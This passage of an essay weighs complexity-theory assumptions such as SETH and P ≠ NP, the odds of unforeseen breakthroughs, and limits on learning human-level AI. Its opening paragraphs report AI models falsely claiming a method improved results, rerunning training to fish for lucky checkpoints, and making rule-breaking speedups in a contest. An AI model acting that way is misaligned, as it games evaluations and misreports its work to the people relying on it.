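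GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain. A more generous assessment gives 35%, but the model's method made training much slower and seems to have come from earlier work. Fable 5 claimed that its method improved performance, but it did not. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and Fable 5 described its own repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Two newer models still did not match SDPO's results, although they had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. The test covers only one invention, and most human attempts to match a published advance would also fail.

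AI systems do better at small improvements than at deeper ones. In a contest to train an image classifier quickly, Fable cut the record from 1.98 to 1.828 seconds, according to *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, although people had to discard other speedups that broke the rules. A similar contest for a small language model has accepted four recent improvements made with AI help, but *An apple picking model for AI R&D* notes that the deeper advances in that contest came from people. One of these advances, a new optimizer called Muon, cut training time by 21%.

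The difference from mathematics may be partly that mathematical results are easier to check. A computer can verify a proof with certainty, while testing a new training method requires expensive experiments whose results vary by chance. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* likewise finds that agents make most of their progress on tasks where success is easy to verify. Methods whose benefit grows with scale are especially hard to recognize because they may look unremarkable, or even harmful, in experiments small enough to repeat many times.

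## How should the chance of an unforeseen breakthrough be weighed?

Nobody could have predicted the algorithms of October 2026 from trends in the cost of training, and the next surprise may be just as hard to foresee. Ten years earlier, theorists had argued about how far to trust assumptions that such a surprise could overturn, and the events of 2026 tested both sides of that argument.

### The moral hazard debate

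In early 2016 Moshe Vardi, then editor-in-chief of Communications of the ACM, published a letter there about the "moral hazard" of assumptions in complexity theory. In economics, moral hazard means taking more risks because someone else will bear the cost. Vardi worried that theorists who get used to relying on one unproved assumption find it easier to rely on a stronger one.

Vardi's main example was edit distance, the smallest number of changes that turns one string of letters into another. The textbook method takes about n² steps. Arturs Backurs and Piotr Indyk had proved in 2015 that no algorithm takes n^(2−ε) steps if the strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH) is true, and a news headline said that computer scientists had spent 40 years looking for a solution that doesn't exist. Vardi admired the theorem but objected to treating SETH as a fact. The only evidence for it was that nobody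 had found a fast enough algorithm for satisfiability, while most progress in the field had come from new algorithms. He wrote that if he had to bet, he would bet on better algorithms rather than better lower bounds.

Theorists lack the tools to prove strong lower bounds outright, so they have to rely on assumptions. In his reply, *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016), Fortnow granted that nobody could be completely confident in the strongest of these, including SETH and the Unique Games Conjecture. But he thought that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them soon, and that they therefore did point to extreme hardness. His examples were edit distance and vertex cover. For vertex cover, a simple method finds a set of points at most twice as large as necessary, and the Unique Games Conjecture implies that no efficient method can guarantee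 a smaller factor.

In October 2026 AI systems refuted SETH and proved the Unique Games Conjecture. The bound for vertex cover now depends only on P ≠ NP. The bound for edit distance can no longer rely on SETH, the assumption named in its paper's title. It may still be true, because Backurs and Indyk's reduction starts from the orthogonal vectors problem, and the conjecture about that problem is open. Fortnow's forecast was right in that SETH lasted another ten years, but his inference from it was weaker, since an assumption can be hard to disprove for reasons that have little to do with whether it is true.

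Vardi's doubts about SETH look well founded. The new algorithms that arrived in October supported his bet, but in November OpenAI and Anthropic proved the lower bounds for matrix multiplication and the permanent, which counted against it. He had also complained that people confuse a better growth rate with a usable algorithm, which is a fair warning about the refutation of SETH itself.

Lipton and Ken Regan judged SETH "just as likely to be true as false" in *Waves, Hazards, and Guesses* (2016). They compared it with general relativity, which physicists trust because it predicted many unusual effects that experiments later confirmed. They argued that a poll of experts is no substitute for such a record. Ryan Williams answered in the comments that SETH did have one success. He and Mihai Pătrașcu had shown in 2010 that it implies a lower bound on how much three people must communicate when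 each has a list on their forehead, sees only the other two lists, and must find out whether any item appears on all three. For lists drawn from n items, the bound is on the order of n bits, and other researchers proved it in 2015 without using SETH.

SETH led to a correct prediction even though it was false. A confirmed prediction is strong evidence for a hypothesis only if it would probably have failed had the hypothesis been false. Aaronson applies this standard when he argues that P ≠ NP has passed "severe tests". The communication bound was a weak test of SETH because it was plausible even if SETH was false.

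### Why "someone may solve it one day" carries little weight

The simplest breakthrough objection is that somebody may find a way around the limit one day. Hearing this should lower our confidence in a limit only if people are more likely to say it when the limit is going to fall than when it is going to hold. But people can say it about any limit. It would have been right in 1960 about multiplying numbers in n² steps and wrong in late October 2026 about multiplying matrices in n^2.25 steps, and it is wrong about the halting problem. Someone who gives a limit a 30% chance of falling should still give it 30% after hearing the objection.

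More specific evidence can change that figure. Suppose that a certain kind of partial success appears in 60% of the cases where a limit later falls, but in only 20% of the cases where it holds. Seeing one would raise the estimate from 30% to 56%. Nobody knows these percentages for most kinds of hint, and some popular hints are unreliable. Computational Complexity considers whether a bound is more likely to be optimal if it is a "pretty" number. The approximation factor of 1.5 for the travelling salesman problem and the n log n bound for multiplying numbers were both pretty, and both have been beaten, though only by tiny amounts. The matrix exponent of 2.25 is also pretty. Gasarch wrote on October 25 that he would believe it was optimal if nobody improved it within 23 days. The proof that it is optimal came 30 days later, so the hint was right in this case.

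The chance that at least one assumption will fail can be much higher than the chance that a particular one will. Aaronson (2026), in *Every call*, writes that it would be "astonishing" luck if every cryptographic protocol now in use survived the new AI mathematicians unharmed. One can agree and still trust most of those protocols. If ten assumptions each had an independent 10% chance of failing, the chance that at least one failed would be about 65%.

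Giving every unproved conjecture a 50% chance of being true is a mistake. In his 2014 defence of P ≠ NP, Aaronson recalls a man on a television comedy show who made the same mistake about the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator. The man argued that it had a 50% chance of destroying the world because nobody had proved that it would or that it wouldn't.

### How far a conditional theorem can be trusted

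Even if its proof is beyond doubt, a conditional theorem's support for its conclusion is no more certain than its assumption. The theorem also links the probabilities of the assumption and the conclusion without showing which one to revise. Someone who gives SETH a 95% chance must give the edit distance bound at least 95%, but someone who sees a 20% chance of a much faster algorithm for edit distance can give SETH at most 80%. A commenter on *Waves, Hazards, and Guesses* mentions an old talk in which Williams presented results of this type as evidence against SETH. The reductions from 3SUM and the shortest-paths problem did eventually yield faster algorithms.

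A long list of consequences can make an assumption look better supported than it is. *Magic To Do* (2016), which discusses modern cryptography, argues that theorems based on hardness assumptions don't explain what about the world makes those assumptions true. If an assumption is false, all the theorems that rest on it fail together. Indyk accepted part of this in his reply to Vardi, writing that it was crucial to find weaker assumptions that support the same results. He added that the reductions were useful in any case, because failed attempts to prove a problem hard had led to better algorithms for it.

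The assumption is only one of the places where an argument can go wrong. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg studied calculations showing that some disaster is extremely unlikely, including those about the Large Hadron Collider. Such a calculation gives the probability of the disaster if the argument is sound. The overall probability is

P(X) = P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | flawed) × P(flawed),

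where X is the disaster. Suppose the calculation gives one in a billion, one such argument in 1,000 has a serious flaw, and the disaster has a chance of one in 1,000 when the argument is flawed. The total is then about one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term.

Ord and colleagues distinguish flaws in an argument's underlying theory, in its model of the situation and in its calculation. In a hardness argument about AI, the theory corresponds roughly to the assumption, the model to the match between the formal problem and the real task, and the calculation to the proof. The proof is now usually the safest of the three. OpenAI withdrew under 1% of the results in its October release within days, and Leech and colleagues report that 42% of the released results came with a complete proof in Lean. Guerzhoy's objection to the Ingenia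 theorem concerns the match between the formal problem and the real task.

### Can a mathematical statement have a probability?

Giving P ≠ NP a probability of 96%, or any other figure between 0 and 1, is problematic because standard probability theory gives every logical truth probability 1 and every contradiction probability 0. If P ≠ NP follows from the axioms of mathematics, its probability is 1, even if nobody ever finds a proof.

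The same difficulty arises with simple facts. The trillion-trillionth decimal digit of π is fixed by arithmetic, but nobody has calculated it, and odds of nine to one against its being a 7 seem fair. The standard theory rules out such odds because it describes a reasoner who sees every consequence of what they know, while real reasoners have only limited computation for working out consequences. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) includes it among the questions on which complexity theory offers a new perspective.

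The philosopher Ian Hacking proposed in 1967 that the rules of probability should apply relative to what a person actually knows, so a statement remains possible for someone who has not yet discovered that it is false. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, gives a mathematical version for reasoners that improve over time. It treats probabilities as prices in a market, where a share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true. It requires that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. An algorithm that meets this condition learns, for example, to price a claim such as "this digit is a 7" at about 10 cents if it has no quick way to find the digit.

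Garrabrant and colleagues proved that such an algorithm exists, but it takes far too much computation to run and its guarantees concern the long run, so it can't give us a probability for P ≠ NP today. Aaronson's 96% is an informal judgement, best read as the odds at which he would bet.

Such figures are still useful for checking whether someone's beliefs are consistent. For example, the Ingenia theorem's assumption implies that P ≠ NP, so someone who is 96% sure that P ≠ NP should be at most 96% sure of the assumption. The figures also show which uncertainty matters most.

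### A worked example

Suppose the Ingenia theorem's assumption has a probability of 0.96, the highest that fits Aaronson's figure. Let r be the probability that, if the assumption is true, the formal problem matches the real task closely enough for the theorem's conclusion to apply. The theorem then supports a probability of at most 0.96r that learning human-level AI is intractable. Any doubt about the proof would lower this further.

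Nobody has measured r, and the values in this table are only illustrative. The last row is for someone who lowered their confidence in P ≠ NP much more than Aaronson did after the refutation of ETH.

| Probability of the assumption | r = 0.9 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.19 |
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.14 |

Lowering the probability of the assumption from 0.96 to 0.90 reduces the result by about five percentage points when r is 0.9 and about one when r is 0.2. Keeping the assumption at 0.96 and lowering r from 0.9 to 0.2 reduces it by 67 points. The breakthrough objection challenges the assumption, but most of the disagreement about the Ingenia theorem is over r. Someone who accepts Guerzhoy's objection will choose a low r, and even a proof of the assumption would then raise the result only from 0.19 to 0.20.

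The remaining 81% is the probability that this argument fails, not the probability that human-level AI is learnable, because the task might be intractable for some other reason. Suppose somebody thinks the chance of that is 30%, setting the argument aside. The formula from Ord and colleagues then puts the total probability of intractability at 0.19 + 0.81 × 0.3, or about 43%. With r at 0.9, it would be about 90%.

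For some tasks, the assumption matters far more than r. If the real task is to predict bits encrypted with RSA, as in Kearns and Valiant's proof, it is the same as the formal problem, so r is close to 1. The limit is then about as well supported as the assumption that RSA is secure, so the possibility of a breakthrough in factoring deserves most of the attention.

### Four questions about a breakthrough

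Anyone who proposes that a particular breakthrough would remove a limit on learning can test the proposal with four questions:

1. Does it remove the assumption that the limit rests on? If the limit is unconditional, the breakthrough has to change the task or get outside the model that the theorem covers.
2. Does it provide a method for the learning problem at issue, or only invalidate a proof?
3. Does the method run fast enough at the sizes people need?
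4. Will it come in time to affect the decision at hand?

How much a small chance of a breakthrough matters depends on how far ahead someone has to plan. If a limit has a 2% chance of falling each year, the chance that it falls within two years is about 4%, which a company planning its next training run might ignore. Over 30 years the chance is 45%, which is too high for a hospital that has to keep encrypted records secret for that long. The yearly rate may also be rising. Patrick, the reader who cited the Kepler conjecture on Fortnow and Gasarch's blog, argues there that AI may soon do the equivalent of hundreds of years of mathematical research in months or days. If so, being sure that AI will not settle a question would be like being sure that people would not have settled it in centuries. Fortnow, who disagrees with Patrick about P versus NP, wrote on the same blog in November that he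 had given up predicting what AI will prove next.

The table applies the questions to one breakthrough that has happened and two that have not.

| Question | Refutation of ETH | Large quantum computer | Proof that P = NP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes the assumption? | Only for limits based on ETH or SETH | Only for limits based on factoring or discrete logarithms | Yes, for every conditional limit in this field |
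| Provides a method for the learning problem? | No | For rules that hide such a problem | Yes, for rules with small circuits |
| Runs at real sizes? | No | Yes, if engineers can build it | Unknown |
| Comes in time? | Already here | Unknown | Unknown, and probably never |

The refutation of ETH fails the second question for most purposes, because it removed the basis for some exact estimates of how long it takes to fit a small network but did not supply a faster way to fit one. It also fails the third question, because the new algorithms are galactic, meaning they are faster only on inputs too large to occur in practice. It fails the first question for the Ingenia theorem and the cryptographic theorems, which never relied on ETH.

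A large quantum computer would do better, but only against a narrow group of limits. It would break the ciphers in Kearns and Valiant's proof, and a learner could use it to predict the encrypted bits at the key sizes people use today. As far as anyone knows, it would not remove the limits that rest on NP-hardness. The answer to the fourth question depends on engineering, and error rates are still far too high.

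A proof that P = NP would fully pass the first question. It would also pass the second, because a learner could then search for the smallest circuit that fits its examples.

Such a proof could easily fail on the third question, because the algorithm might be too slow to use even if its exponent were not enormous. Vardi remarked in his letter that polynomials of degree above four already grow quite fast. For an input of size one million, a computer that takes 10¹⁸ steps per second finishes n⁴ steps in 12 days but needs about 32,000 years for n⁵ steps.

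A breakthrough that depends on several uncertain steps can be much less likely than any one of them. If there is a 4% chance that P = NP, a one-in-four chance that a usable algorithm would then exist, and a one-in-four chance that somebody would find it within 20 years, the chance of all three is 0.25%, or one in 400. The two one-in-four figures are only illustrative.

The 0.25% figure is the chance of removing the limits on learning by one particular route. Multiplying the probabilities of its steps leaves out every other route, such as building a learner suited to the regularities in human behaviour. The chance that somebody builds such a learner depends on r and on ordinary progress in machine learning, and the 0.25% figure is not an estimate of it.
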